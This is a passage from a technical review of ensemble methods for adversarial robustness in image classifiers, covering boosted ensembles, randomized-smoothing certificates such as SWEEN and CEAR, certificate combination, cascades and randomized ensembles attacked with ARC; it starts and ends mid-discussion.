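| One ResNet-152, slightly larger than the five together | 82.67 | 52.32 |
| RobBoost, five members | 82.78 | 53.28 |
| MRBoost, two members | 84.97 | 52.97 |
| MRBoost, five members | 86.16 | 54.42 |

The ensemble of five boosted members beat the ensemble of five trained end to end by 2.7 points under attack and 3.6 on clean images. Part of that difference probably comes from the new loss, which added 0.9 points under attack to a single ResNet-18. The boosted ensemble also beat RobBoost by 1.1 points under attack. The main comparison omits the simplest alternative, five separately trained robust networks with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires boosting.

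Zhang and colleagues found that five networks trained end to end were no more robust than their first member alone. This also conflicts with the result of Grefenstette and colleagues, whose jointly trained pair clearly beat a wider network. Differences in network size or training schedule may explain the conflict, but neither study shows whether they do. The robust accuracies in the table may also be a few points too high, since a Wide ResNet trained with the new loss had 55.40% accuracy under the same PGD attack but 52.07% under AutoAttack.

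### AdaBoost with adversarially trained networks

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, gives its members different weights. *A deep dive into the robustness of AdaBoost Ensembling* (Dwivedi, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts multiclass AdaBoost to adversarial training. Each small convolutional network trains on attacked MNIST images. The network's errors on those images determine its weight in the final vote, using the ten-class form of the log-odds rule, and the images it misclassifies count more in training the next network.

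The best ensemble had 15 networks of five layers each. It labelled 96.72% of clean images correctly and withstood 91.88% of the attacks at a budget of 78/255, or about 0.306. The ensemble did better than a single network in every setting tested.

The attack was too weak to support a claim of white-box robustness. Dwivedi computed it only on the member with the largest weight, so the single network faced a direct attack while the ensemble faced one transferred from one of its fifteen members. The attack also took 20 steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.06 from its starting point, a fifth of the budget. An ensemble without any adversarial training withstood up to 20% of these attacks, compared with none for a single network, which suggests how much attacking only one member overstates an ensemble's robustness. Dwivedi acknowledges that the attack used one member and was weak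 by current standards, and notes that another method had reached 99% on MNIST.

Robustness rose with the number of members up to about 30 and then declined. Dwivedi suggested that many members with small weights outvoted a few good ones, but did not test this.

### Comparing weighting rules on the same members

Dwivedi did not test the same networks with equal weights, so the thesis cannot show whether weights based on attacked images helped. The main experiments on adaptive smoothing, MixedNUTS and margin boosting also do not compare equal weights, weights fitted on clean images and weights fitted on attacked images for the same ensemble members.

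Bai and colleagues varied the weights of a pair of ResNet-18s, one of which was robust. Weights proportional to clean accuracy would give the robust model 0.467, at which the margin condition protects no images. Equal weights would give it 0.5, where a small change in weight greatly changes how many images are protected. At a weight of 0.6, the robust model needs a margin of 0.67, well below its median margin of 0.933 under attack.

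That pair is an extreme case because one member has no robustness. For the three robust networks of Devvrit and colleagues, weights proportional to accuracy under attack would be 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. These weights would seldom change the result of a hard vote.

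## Ensembles with a proved radius of safety

A certificate proves that no change to an image within a given distance alters the classifier's prediction, even if the attacker knows every member and all the ensemble weights. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain such proofs for large image classifiers. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most frequent label.

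### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing can start from any classifier $F$ that outputs a label. It adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and the smoothed classifier outputs the class that $F$ would choose most often:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(F(x+\eta) = c\right) \quad \text{with } \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p$ be the probability of this top class. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that, if $p$ is above one half, $G$ keeps its answer under every perturbation with an L2 length below

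$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.84$ means that 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 for a top-class probability of 0.80, 0.64 for 0.90 and 1.16 for 0.99.

Moving the image by a distance $r$ shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the proof uses the overlap between the old and new clouds to limit how much probability the top class can lose. The top class loses the most if $F$ assigns it exactly the copies on one side of a plane perpendicular to the shift. Even then, its probability after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than $R$. The proof doesn't depend on how $F$ works, so it also holds when $F$ is an ensemble.

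Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure estimates it by classifying noisy copies of the image. It uses 100 copies to find the likely top class, then a fresh set, usually of 100,000, to compute a lower limit for $p$ with 99.9% confidence. If 80% of the fresh copies receive the same label, using the lower limit instead of 80% reduces the radius only from 0.42 to 0.41. With 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.35. If the lower limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.99993, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

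More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to a colour value is half its full range, so the networks have to train on noisy images to be of any use. A 110-layer ResNet trained this way classified 79.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at σ = 0.25, 68.7% at 0.5 and 51.4% at 1.0.

Researchers summarise the results in two ways. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The average certified radius is the mean over all test images, counting errors and abstentions as zero.

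### Why averaging members lengthens the radius

Near a decision boundary, noise pushes some copies to the wrong side, which lowers $p$. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, showed that averaging several networks reduces this effect. Suppose that noise gives each member's margin a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $v$, and that the margins of any two members have a correlation of $z$. The average of $k$ margins still has mean $\mu$. Its variance combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each divided by $k^2$:

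$$\frac{k v + k(k-1) z v}{k^2} = v \, \frac{1 + z(k-1)}{k}$$

For five members with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 times that of a single member. Adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.5 times the single-member variance, because averaging does not remove the variation the members share.

With two classes and normally distributed margins, $p$ equals $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{v})$, so the radius is $\sigma\mu/\sqrt{v}$. Multiplying the variance by 0.6 therefore multiplies the radius by $1/\sqrt{0.6}$, or 1.29. If each member had $p = 0.80$ and a radius of 0.42, the ensemble would have $p = 0.86$ and a radius of 0.54. Averaging lowers $p$ when the mean margin is negative. If each member classified 40% of the noisy copies correctly, the ensemble would classify 37% correctly.

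With unequal weights, the ratio becomes $z + (1-z)\sum_m w_m^2$. The same expression set the distance to the decision boundary in the linear case, but with the cosine between gradients in place of the correlation. For linear margins, the correlation equals the cosine, because noise moves two margins together exactly to the extent that their gradients align. Equal weights again give the lowest ratio if the members are equally good.

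Horváth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, averaging the logits of ten ResNet-110s with equal weights. The networks differed only in their random seed. The table gives average certified radii for ordinary training on noisy images, consistency training (which also rewards similar outputs for different noisy copies of an image), and adversarial training on noisy images.

| Training | One network | Ten networks |
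|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 |
| Noisy adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 |

Networks whose predictions already varied little under noise gained less from averaging, as the theory predicts. A few members gave most of the benefit. In another test, with ResNet-20s trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five and 0.517 for fifty.

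Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, and the same computation would let a single network classify ten times as many noisy copies. The extra copies improve the estimate of $p$ but, unlike averaging networks, do not raise $p$. For the network trained on noisy images, they raised the average radius only to 0.552, compared with the ensemble's 0.648. For consistency training, they raised it to 0.752, almost level with the ensemble's 0.756. Most of that increase came from radii just above 1.9, which are too large to certify with 100,000 copies. At a radius of 1.00, the ensemble certified 38.6% of images and the single network 36.4%.

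### SWEEN: weights fitted on noisy images

A year earlier, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) had combined smoothing with fitted weights in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied transfer on ImageNet.) Their method, SWEEN, takes a weighted average of the probabilities from networks already trained on noisy images. It adjusts only the ensemble weights and leaves the networks' parameters unchanged.

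If $g_m$ is the average of member $m$'s probabilities over the noise, the smoothed ensemble is simply the weighted average of the smoothed members:

$$g(x) = \sum_m w_m \, g_m(x)$$

With the members fixed, choosing weights that minimise the cross-entropy of $g$ is a convex problem, but estimating each $g_m(x)$ would take many noisy copies of every image. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights by minimising the ensemble's cross-entropy on individual noisy copies. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the average loss over the copies is never below the loss of their averaged probabilities, so it is an upper bound on the intended loss. They report that this method was much faster and gave comparable results. In one experiment, training the members took almost 34 hours and fitting the weights took 90 seconds.

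For CIFAR-10, 2,000 images from the training set were set aside for fitting the weights, and the members were trained on the rest. For ImageNet, the members were trained on the whole training set, and the weights were then fitted on a thousandth of it, about 1,300 images. The ImageNet weights could therefore favour whichever member had fitted its training images most closely. Adding fresh noise to the images probably reduces this bias, because a member never sees the same noisy copy twice, but the members have still been trained on the underlying images.

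The next table gives the average certified radius at σ = 0.5. MACER is a training method that directly increases an estimate of the certified radius. Members trained without MACER had ordinary training on noisy images.

| Dataset | Members | Best member | SWEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNets with 20, 26 and 32 layers | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR-10 | Six ResNets with 20 to 110 layers | 0.574 | 0.680 |
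| CIFAR-10 | Eight ResNet-110s | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Six ResNets trained with MACER | 0.701 | 0.751 |
| ImageNet | ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers | 0.726 | 0.781 |
| ImageNet | Three ResNet-50s | 0.727 | 0.816 |

An ensemble of six different network designs certified 31.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.00, while no single member certified more than 24.7%. An ensemble of eight copies of one design did slightly better, so the gain doesn't depend on mixing architectures. Small networks can also match a large one with less training time. With MACER training, an ensemble of the three smallest ResNets reached an average certified radius of 0.727 after a total of 33.9 hours, while a single ResNet-110 reached 0.726 after 49.4 hours.

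Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted ensemble's loss comes arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable by a broad class of mixtures of such networks, given enough random members, images for fitting, and noisy copies of those images. The number of members in their bound grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the gap takes up to sixteen times as many. The theorem needs large numbers, as they acknowledge, so it explains little about ensembles of three to eight members.

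### SWEEN under attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked the smallest SWEEN ensemble and its three members with AutoAttack, estimating each smoothed classifier's output from 128 noisy copies of each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with one column for each L2 budget.

| Classifier | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, attacked | 72.5 | 64.7 | 55.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
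| ResNet-26, attacked | 74.5 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-32, attacked | 73.8 | 64.5 | 55.3 | 45.0 | 35.3 |
| SWEEN, attacked | 75.0 | 67.0 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 39.9 |
| SWEEN, certified | 70.9 | 61.4 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 27.7 |

The ensemble was more accurate than its best member at every budget, by 0.5 points without an attack and by 2.9 at a budget of 1.00. Its true robust accuracy at that budget should lie between the certified 27.7% and the measured 39.9%. The proved advantage was larger than the measured one: at a radius of 1.00, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of any member. Part of the longer radius may therefore come from a tighter proof, and actual resistance may have increased less. A random classifier is also hard to attack well, and 128 copies give only a rough gradient.

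### An objection to SWEEN's certificates

Horváth and colleagues declined to compare their numbers with SWEEN's. They argue that SWEEN ignores the statistical confidence of its sampling and does not correct for testing several hypotheses, so its results describe average robustness over a dataset and do not certify individual images.

The correction matters if someone estimates each smoothed member separately and combines the estimates. If six estimates each fail with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 0.006. The correction isn't needed if the procedure smooths the finished ensemble as one classifier, because there is only one estimate per image. Liu and colleagues report that they certified all their results with the standard algorithm, using 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001. If they applied the algorithm to the weighted ensemble's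 labels, each image has a certificate as strong as those of Horváth and colleagues. The objection clearly applies to SWEEN's theorems, which concern averages over a data distribution, but less clearly to its experiments.

### What the fitted weights added

Liu and colleagues never tested equal weights, so SWEEN's larger radii could come entirely from averaging rather than from the choice of weights. The rows for an average in their tables give the mean of the members' separate scores, not the score of an ensemble that averages their outputs.

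The results of Horváth and colleagues allow an indirect comparison between fitted and equal weights. Both groups combined ResNet-110s trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. SWEEN used eight networks with fitted weights, while Horváth and colleagues used ten with equal weights. The table gives the average certified radius of a single network and of the ensemble in each study, with the relative gain.

| Noise σ | SWEEN, fitted weights | Horváth and colleagues, equal weights |
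|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.496 to 0.572 (15%) | 0.450 to 0.541 (20%) |
| 0.50 | 0.581 to 0.691 (19%) | 0.535 to 0.648 (21%) |
| 1.00 | 0.566 to 0.623 (10%) | 0.532 to 0.607 (14%) |

Equal weights gave at least as large a relative gain as fitted weights at every noise level, which shows that an ensemble can gain this much without fitted weights. It doesn't prove that equal weights are better, because the studies differ in training time, test images and number of members.

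Horváth and colleagues also made the direct comparison that SWEEN lacks. They combined the same ten ResNet-110s in four ways at σ = 0.25. For the weighted version, they fitted one weight per member on a held-out set.

| Combination | Trained on noisy images | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logits, equal weights | 0.541 | 0.583 |
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | 0.540 | 0.584 |
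| Average of logits, fitted weights | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Hard vote, equal weights | 0.529 | 0.574 |

For networks trained on noisy images, averaging raised the radius from 0.450 for one network to 0.541, and fitting the weights then lowered it by 0.003. That loss is too small to count against fitted weights in general, because each result comes from only 500 test images and, in a related experiment, ensembles of five ResNet-20s with different seeds varied with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Still, fitted weights showed no sign of a benefit, which the variance formula explains. Ten networks of one design have similar margins, so unequal weights mainly undo some of the averaging.

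Fitting the weights can help more when the members differ. Horváth and colleagues combined three networks trained by different methods, whose average radii were 0.546, 0.542 and 0.518 individually. The best two together reached 0.572, but adding the third lowered this to 0.567. They attribute the drop to the third network being weaker. Giving it a smaller weight might have reduced the drop, but they did not test fitted weights on these three networks.

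All these certificates use the L2 norm, and they give weak guarantees for the usual L-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.75 covers every L-infinity change of up to 8/255, since the largest has an L2 length of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, the best ensemble of Horváth and colleagues certified 25.0% of images at that radius. The strongest adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not proved. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, since an L2 ball of radius 1.74 also contains many changes that exceed 8/255 at individual pixels.

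### Conditions on gradients and margins

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Zhuolin Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied weighted averages and a rule that follows the member with the largest margin. They proved that, under a smoothness assumption, diverse gradients and large margins among the members are both sufficient and necessary for an ensemble to have a large certified radius.

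The reasoning for a weighted average applies the bound behind TRS to the ensemble's margin. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average margin over a rival class and $\bar g$ the weighted average of the members' margin gradients. Suppose this averaged gradient changes by at most β per unit of L2 distance. A perturbation of length $r$ can then lower the margin by at most $r\|\bar g\| + \beta r^2/2$, so the prediction is safe from the rival class if

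$$\bar\mu > r\|\bar g\| + \frac{\beta}{2} r^2$$

Conversely, an attacker who moves the input a distance $r$ directly against $\bar g$ lowers the margin by at least $r\|\bar g\| - \beta r^2/2$, so an ensemble with an average margin below that amount is not safe. Diverse gradients make $\bar g$ short, and large margins raise the left-hand side.

Smoothing provides the limit on β that ordinary networks lack. For averaged probabilities, the limit is about $1/\sigma^2$, or 4 at σ = 0.5, so the sufficient and necessary conditions differ by $4r^2$. At $r = 0.1$ the difference is 0.04, and the conditions are nearly the same. At $r = 0.5$ it is 1, the largest margin that probabilities allow, and the conditions are of little use for telling which ensembles are safe.

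Yang, Li and colleagues found that standard ensembles improved certified robustness only marginally over a single model, whereas Horváth and colleagues report gains of 5% to 21% in average radius. To improve on standard ensembles, Yang, Li and colleagues train the members together, with additional rewards for diverse gradients and large margins. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier single models and ensembles. As with the empirical defences, the emphasis moves from choosing the weights to training the members.

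### CEAR: weights from certified accuracy

In June 2026, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues returned to the choice of weights in *CEAR*, setting them by how much each member can certify. CEAR trains five networks, each on images with a different amount of noise, between 0.25 and 0.75 for a base level of 0.5. The networks learn from a teacher network's probabilities rather than from the true labels alone. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature between 2 and 6 spreads its probability over more classes, so the networks also learn from a picture of a cat that cats look more like dogs than like ships.

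The weights come from a held-out set shared by all members. If $a_m$ is the certified accuracy of member $m$ on that set, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{a_m}{\sum_j a_j}$$

These weights can differ from each other more than weights proportional to clean accuracy do, because certified accuracy at a large radius is low and a gap of a few points therefore changes the weights more. If three members have certified accuracies of 12%, 10% and 7%, their weights are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.24. The weights thus depend on the choice of radius, which Sadig and colleagues do not specify.

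The paper compares these weights with the geometric median, which is the set of class probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' own probabilities. With two classes, it is the ordinary median. In the earlier example, where three members give cat 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the median is 0.4, so the ensemble predicts dog, while the equal average predicts cat. Raising the first member's probability to 0.999 leaves the median at 0.4, so one extreme member has limited influence. It is unclear whether the experiments used this median, because the paper's analysis of running time describes averaging log-probabilities instead. That gives the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging logits and does not limit an extreme member's influence in this way.

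Sadig and colleagues conclude that the median works better at small radii and the weighted average at large ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, for instance, the weighted average certified 20% of images at a radius of 1.00, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for a single smoothed network. They chose the best method for each range of radii from the same results they report, so the rule has not been tested independently.

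The validation set raises a similar problem, because the formulas for the weights and for the reported certified accuracy both refer to it. If the formulas are taken literally, Sadig and colleagues measured the ensembles on images that had helped to set their weights. The bias is probably small, since five proportional weights can adapt only a little to a particular set of images, but a separate test set would remove it.

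The experiments lack the most useful baseline, an average of probabilities with equal weights. The appendix has rows marked "MV", presumably for a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, with members trained at different noise levels, the weighted average beat this vote at every radius at σ = 1.0, for example by 20% to 17% at a radius of 1.00. At σ = 0.5, the vote was ahead by one to three points at radii of 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50. When all members had the same training noise, the vote matched or beat the weighted average at every radius from 0.50 upwards at σ = 1.0. These results hint that weights help more when members differ, but they don't isolate the effect of the weights, because a hard vote also discards the members' confidence.

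CEAR's advantage over SWEEN also depends on comparing it with a weak version of SWEEN. The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at σ = 0.5. The first four rows come from Sadig and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues.

| Classifier | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 64 | 55 | 38 | 15 | 5 |
| SWEEN, repeated by Sadig and colleagues | 68 | 56 | 44 | 20 | 8 |
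| CEAR, geometric median, same training noise | 70 | 58 | 44 | 25 | 11 |
| CEAR, weighted, varied training noise | 68 | 56 | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| One ResNet-110, original SWEEN study | 68.7 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| SWEEN with six members, original study | 71.7 | 63.1 | 53.9 | 31.0 | 15.3 |

SWEEN's original results are higher than CEAR's at every radius in the table. A single ResNet-110 from the SWEEN study does about as well as CEAR's ensemble of five ResNet-110s. The two studies may have certified different images, and the SWEEN study trained its networks for 400 epochs. Even so, CEAR's ensemble does not clearly beat one well-trained network, so its results do not show that the ensemble is worth the computation.

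Some of CEAR's figures are also hard to accept. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, yet on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the single network's rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the weighted ensemble has 5% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.00, but the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence is 1.9. A larger sample or a lower confidence level would allow a radius of 2.00, but Sadig and colleagues do not report which settings they used.

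### CEAR's attack test

Sadig and colleagues designed CEAR's noise and soft labels partly to obscure the gradients that an attacker follows. Obscuring gradients cannot inflate a certificate, because the proof does not use them, but it can make a test with gradient attacks misleading. The test used three of AutoAttack's four attacks and left out Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The table gives the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

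| Classifier | L2 budget 0.35 | L-infinity budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 33.18 | 96.56 |
| SWEEN | 45.29 | 60.10 |
| CEAR, geometric median | 19.9 | 48.31 |
| CEAR, weighted | 16.79 | 46.00 |

Sadig and colleagues attacked the single network directly, but they attacked the ensembles one member at a time and then measured how often the resulting images fooled the whole ensemble. The drop in the attack's success rate from 96.56% to 46% therefore reflects both any real gain in robustness and the attacker's ignorance of four of the five members, as in the early tests by Strauss and colleagues. The comparison with SWEEN is fairer because both ensembles faced the same kind of attack. Even so, attacking one member defeated CEAR almost half the time, and attacking the combined output should succeed more often.

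The attacked classifier may also differ from the certified one. For CIFAR-10, Sadig and colleagues list noise of 0.03 for prediction, but they certified the ensemble with noise between 0.25 and 1.0. They also do not say whether their attack averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise.

### Combining certificates instead of outputs

SWEEN and CEAR smooth the ensemble as a whole. Other methods compute a proof for each member and then combine the proofs. Some of these need no noise and instead track the range of possible values through every layer of a network to compute a lower limit on its margin for all perturbations within the budget. This limit holds with certainty, but it is difficult to compute for large networks.

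If member $m$'s margin can never fall below $\ell_m$ within the budget, the margin of a weighted average of logits can never fall below

$$\sum_m w_m \, \ell_m$$

In *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Huan Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) used guaranteed margins to choose the weights. Suppose member A has guaranteed margins of 0.6 on one image and −0.2 on another, while B has −0.1 and 0.4. Each member alone certifies only the image on which its margin is positive, but a weighted average certifies both if A's weight is between 0.14 and 0.67. They searched for weights that improve these margins over many images, adjusting one weight at a time. They report that the resulting ensembles of robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR networks were more robust than a plain average.

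This differs from the comparison by Horváth and colleagues, where fitted weights did not help. One possible reason is that Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh optimised the guarantee itself, whereas Horváth and colleagues used a held-out set to fit weights for ten nearly interchangeable networks.

A hard vote can also combine certificates. If members that together hold more than half the weight are each certified for the same class at a radius $r$, no perturbation of length up to $r$ can change the result. For example, if three equally weighted members agree and have radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the vote is safe up to 0.5, because two of them are certified to that radius. On a single image, such a vote can never certify a larger radius than its best member, but smoothing the ensemble as a whole can, because averaging raises the probability of the top class before the certificate is calculated.

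A cascade seems to combine certified members with less computation. It consults them in order and returns the answer of the first one that can certify its prediction at the required radius. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this member's certificate cannot be treated as a certificate for the whole cascade.

Suppose the first member cannot certify an image of a cat, so the cascade runs the second, which certifies "cat". This certificate guarantees only that the second member will output "cat" for every image within the radius. At some nearby image, the first member may certify "dog", and the cascade then returns "dog" without running the second. Both members' certificates are correct, but the cascade's claim that its output stays the same within the radius is false. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this flaw.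 In one case, a cascade's certificates indicated that it was correct and robust on 97% of test images, but its accuracy under the attack was only 11%.

An ensemble can consult its members in order and stop early without invalidating the proof if the early stop is part of the classifier that labels each noisy copy, as it is in both methods described here. Horváth and colleagues rank their members by accuracy on held-out noisy images and stop when the first few agree on a noisy copy. For ten ResNet-110s with consistency training, stopping after five agreeing members cut the certification time by more than a third and left the average radius at 0.583. SWEEN has a similar shortcut that consults the members with the largest weights first. At σ = 0.5, it cut the number of network evaluations per image from 600,600 to about 350,000, while the average radius fell from 0.680 to 0.672.

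## Using the weights as probabilities of picking one classifier

An ensemble can pick one member at random for each image, using the weights as probabilities, and output that member's label. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first member labels about 60% of the images. Classifying an image this way takes no more computation than running a single network, whereas a vote requires running every member. All the members must still stay in memory. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, randomizes the image rather than the choice of member.

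The attacker may know every member and every probability, but has to choose the perturbation before the draw. If $f_m$ gives the label from member $m$, the expected robust accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_m w_m \, \mathbf{1}\left[f_m(x+\delta) = y\right] \right]$$

The sum is the probability of a correct label. The attacker makes this probability as small as possible for each image, and the result is the average of these minimums over all test images.

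### Two members and one attacker

Suppose two members correctly label a photograph of a cat. Within the perturbation budget, one change fools the first member and another fools the second, but no change fools both. If the defender always uses the same member, an attacker who knows which one it is can always cause an error. If the defender picks each member with probability 0.5, the ensemble is right half the time, because either change fools only one member. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the attacker targets the first member, and the ensemble is right only 20% of the time.

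If a single change fools both members, the ensemble is wrong on every draw, whatever the probabilities. Such a change is easier to find when the attacker may alter the image more. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues that how well adversarial examples transfer between networks depends strongly on the size of the allowed change.

A soft vote of the same two members gives each altered image a fixed label, so the attacker either always wins on a given photograph or never does. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the only other label is dog. The first change leaves the members with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 for cat, and the second leaves them with 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the average for cat is 0.55 after the first change and 0.45 after the second, so the attacker always wins by using the second. If the second change had lowered the second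 member's probability only to 0.3, the average would be 0.55 after either change, and the attacker would never win. A soft vote can therefore do better or worse than picking one member at random, depending on the members' confidence.

### The game-theoretic argument

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued for random ensembles by treating attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses a two-class classifier to lower the error rate, and the attacker tries to raise it by altering each image within an L2 budget.

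The attacker also incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered image. A second version bases the penalty on the size of the changes. The penalty leads the attacker to alter only images close enough to the decision boundary to be pushed across it. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by altering images pointlessly, and the game can settle into a trivial equilibrium.

Cats near the boundary then end up on the dog side, and dogs on the cat side. The defender's best reply is to change the labels in these regions, but this creates new boundaries for the attacker to exploit. Pinot and colleagues prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best reply to the other, which means the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

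The mixture uses the original classifier with probability α and a second classifier, the best reply to the attack on the original, with probability 1 − α. If α is above both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised error than the original classifier. Altering an image to fool only the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker doesn't do it. Altering an image to fool only the original now succeeds with probability α instead of every time.

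Much of this argument depends on the penalty. At λ = 0.01, α must be above 0.99, and the theorem does not cover an attacker who faces no penalty, as in standard tests of robust accuracy. The theorem also assumes an exact best reply, which training can only approximate, and an attacker who does not randomize. It compares each mixture with the classifier it was built from, so some other deterministic classifier may still do better than the mixture.

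Pinot and colleagues turned the argument into a method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, then trains a second normally on images altered to fool the first. The ensemble picks the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, they report 55% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 40% and 26%.

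The CIFAR-10 result looks too high. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, an attacker who ignores the second network can fool the first on 58% of images. On those images the ensemble is right at most 20% of the time, even if the second network never makes a mistake. Its expected accuracy is then at most 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2, or 53.6%, so this simple attack would reduce accuracy more than the one in the test.

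### An attack aimed between the members

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced the problem to the test's use of PGD on the members' expected loss, because raising that loss does not necessarily lower the expected accuracy. For example, two linear members might each have a margin of 0.8, with gradients of length one at right angles to each other. With an L2 budget of 1, a full step against either gradient fools that member, but a full step against their average lowers each margin by only 0.71 and fools neither. Accuracy on this image would therefore be 100% under PGD on the expected loss, although a better attack reduces it to 50%.

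The ARC attack checks the members' labels directly. In every round, it goes through the members, starting with the one most likely to be picked. It approximates each member as linear near the current image and moves the image towards that member's nearest decision boundary. It keeps a change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new pairs with BAT and attacked them both ways. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

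| Network and dataset | Robust network alone, PGD | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

For the first pair, an apparent gain of 15 points in accuracy became a drop of five. The single networks in the table were tested only against PGD, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction is clear. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and tested each setting with ARC, always using the robust network gave the highest accuracy. Restarting PGD from ten random points did not expose the problem. It raised the first pair's measured accuracy to 62.95%, because the restarts selected for high values of the loss function.

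ARC also defeated an ensemble whose members rarely shared adversarial examples. Three networks trained with DVERGE each correctly labelled about 87% of the images made to fool another member. When one of the three was picked at random with equal probability, accuracy was 43.36% under PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Under ARC, an attacked image therefore fooled about 2.6 of the three members on average. A low transfer rate means that attacks on one member seldom fool the others by accident, but a joint search can still find changes that fool them all.

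Recent evidence for switching between models has the same limitation. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) attacked ten image classifiers one at a time and found that the altered images transferred poorly to the others, so switching to a model that had not been the target recovered accuracy. Switching therefore helps against an attacker who has targeted one known model, but the experiment did not include an attack on all ten together. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines random choice among classifiers with ensemble learning.

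Even ARC gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already noted that attacking the members' average can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also showed that constructing an optimal attack on many classifiers is NP-hard in general, even if they are linear, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

### When a draw helps

In a second paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out when a random ensemble can beat its best member. With two members, every image falls into one of five groups. The share of images in each group is invented for this example.

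| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Fair draw is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | 20% | 50% |
| Fool both at once | 25% | 0% |
| Fool only the first member | 5% | 50% |
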